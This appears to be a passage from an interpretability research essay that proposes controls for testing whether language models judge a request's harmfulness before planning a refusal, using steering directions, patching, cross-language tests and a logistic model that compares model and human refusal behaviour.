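*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that the layer where a probe reads emotion best isn't the layer where changing the emotion works best. To avoid exaggerating the effect, researchers should choose the layer using one set of requests and test it on another. They should also add random directions of the same size to check whether any change that large would have the same effect. Elazar and colleagues deleted random directions from BERT for the same reason.

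Refusal alone doesn't show that the model's judgment changed, since adding a refusal direction also makes a model refuse. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* tests judgment separately by asking the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "No" and "Certainly" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". However, a refusal direction that promotes the word "No" would also leave the answer unchanged. Asking half of the questions the other way round ("Is this request safe?") would control for this.

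If the altered judgment changes both the plan and the answer, the researchers can restore the original plan while keeping the judgment altered. If the claim is right, the answer should then return most of the way to normal. If the answer stays altered, the judgment must also affect it by a route that bypasses the plan. Weng and colleagues did something similar for refusal, and found that restoring later parts of the network substantially reduced the effect of changes they had made earlier.

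Researchers should choose new settings where the accounts predict different behavior. In a long task that becomes harmful halfway through, a model that judges first should stop before planning the harmful step, while one that plans first should form the plan and then object. Testing across languages would also help. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* found a much stronger signal for harm in English than in the Indian languages it tested. If refusals depend on that signal, its strength in each language should predict which languages will have the most missed refusals.

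### Does the human comparison improve predictions?

If the claim passed all these tests, developers would know how the model had behaved and how its answers depend on its judgment of harm. Mineault and colleagues want brain-trained vision networks to compete with the best existing defences. The human comparison should meet a similar standard by improving predictions that already use past behaviour and the results of interventions.

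It can't do so by adding information about the model. Once an analysis includes the model's full processing order, its similarity to the human order is just a calculation from that order and a standard that is the same for every model. With $O$ for the order, $h(O)$ for its similarity to the human one and $B$ for behaviour,

$$P(B\mid O,\,h(O))=P(B\mid O)$$

The comparison can still help by bringing in what we know about people. If a human-like order leads to human-like generalisation, people's responses to a new request should help to predict the model's response, and they should help more for models whose order is more human-like. Researchers could test this with

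$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=b_{ij}+(\beta_0+\beta_1 s_j)\,u_i$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that model $j$ refuses request $i$, and $b_{ij}$ is the prediction from past behaviour and interventions. $u_i$ is the share of people who would decline the request, measured relative to the average request, and $s_j$ is how human-like the model's order is. A positive $\beta_0$ would be unsurprising, because models learn from human text and often from human ratings. How useful it is to know the order depends on $\beta_1$, and on whether including the order improves predictions for models and settings that the researchers didn't use to fit the equation.

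That test needs many models, because each model has only one value of $s_j$, however many requests it answers. With 18 models and two other properties to control for, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, and models from the same family don't count as fully independent. If $\beta_1$ is close to zero, developers can ignore the human comparison. If it is clearly positive, a human-like order helps predict what a model will do. But $u_i$ is the share of people who would decline a request, whether or not they should, so a model with a more human-like order will also follow people more closely on the requests they misjudge.
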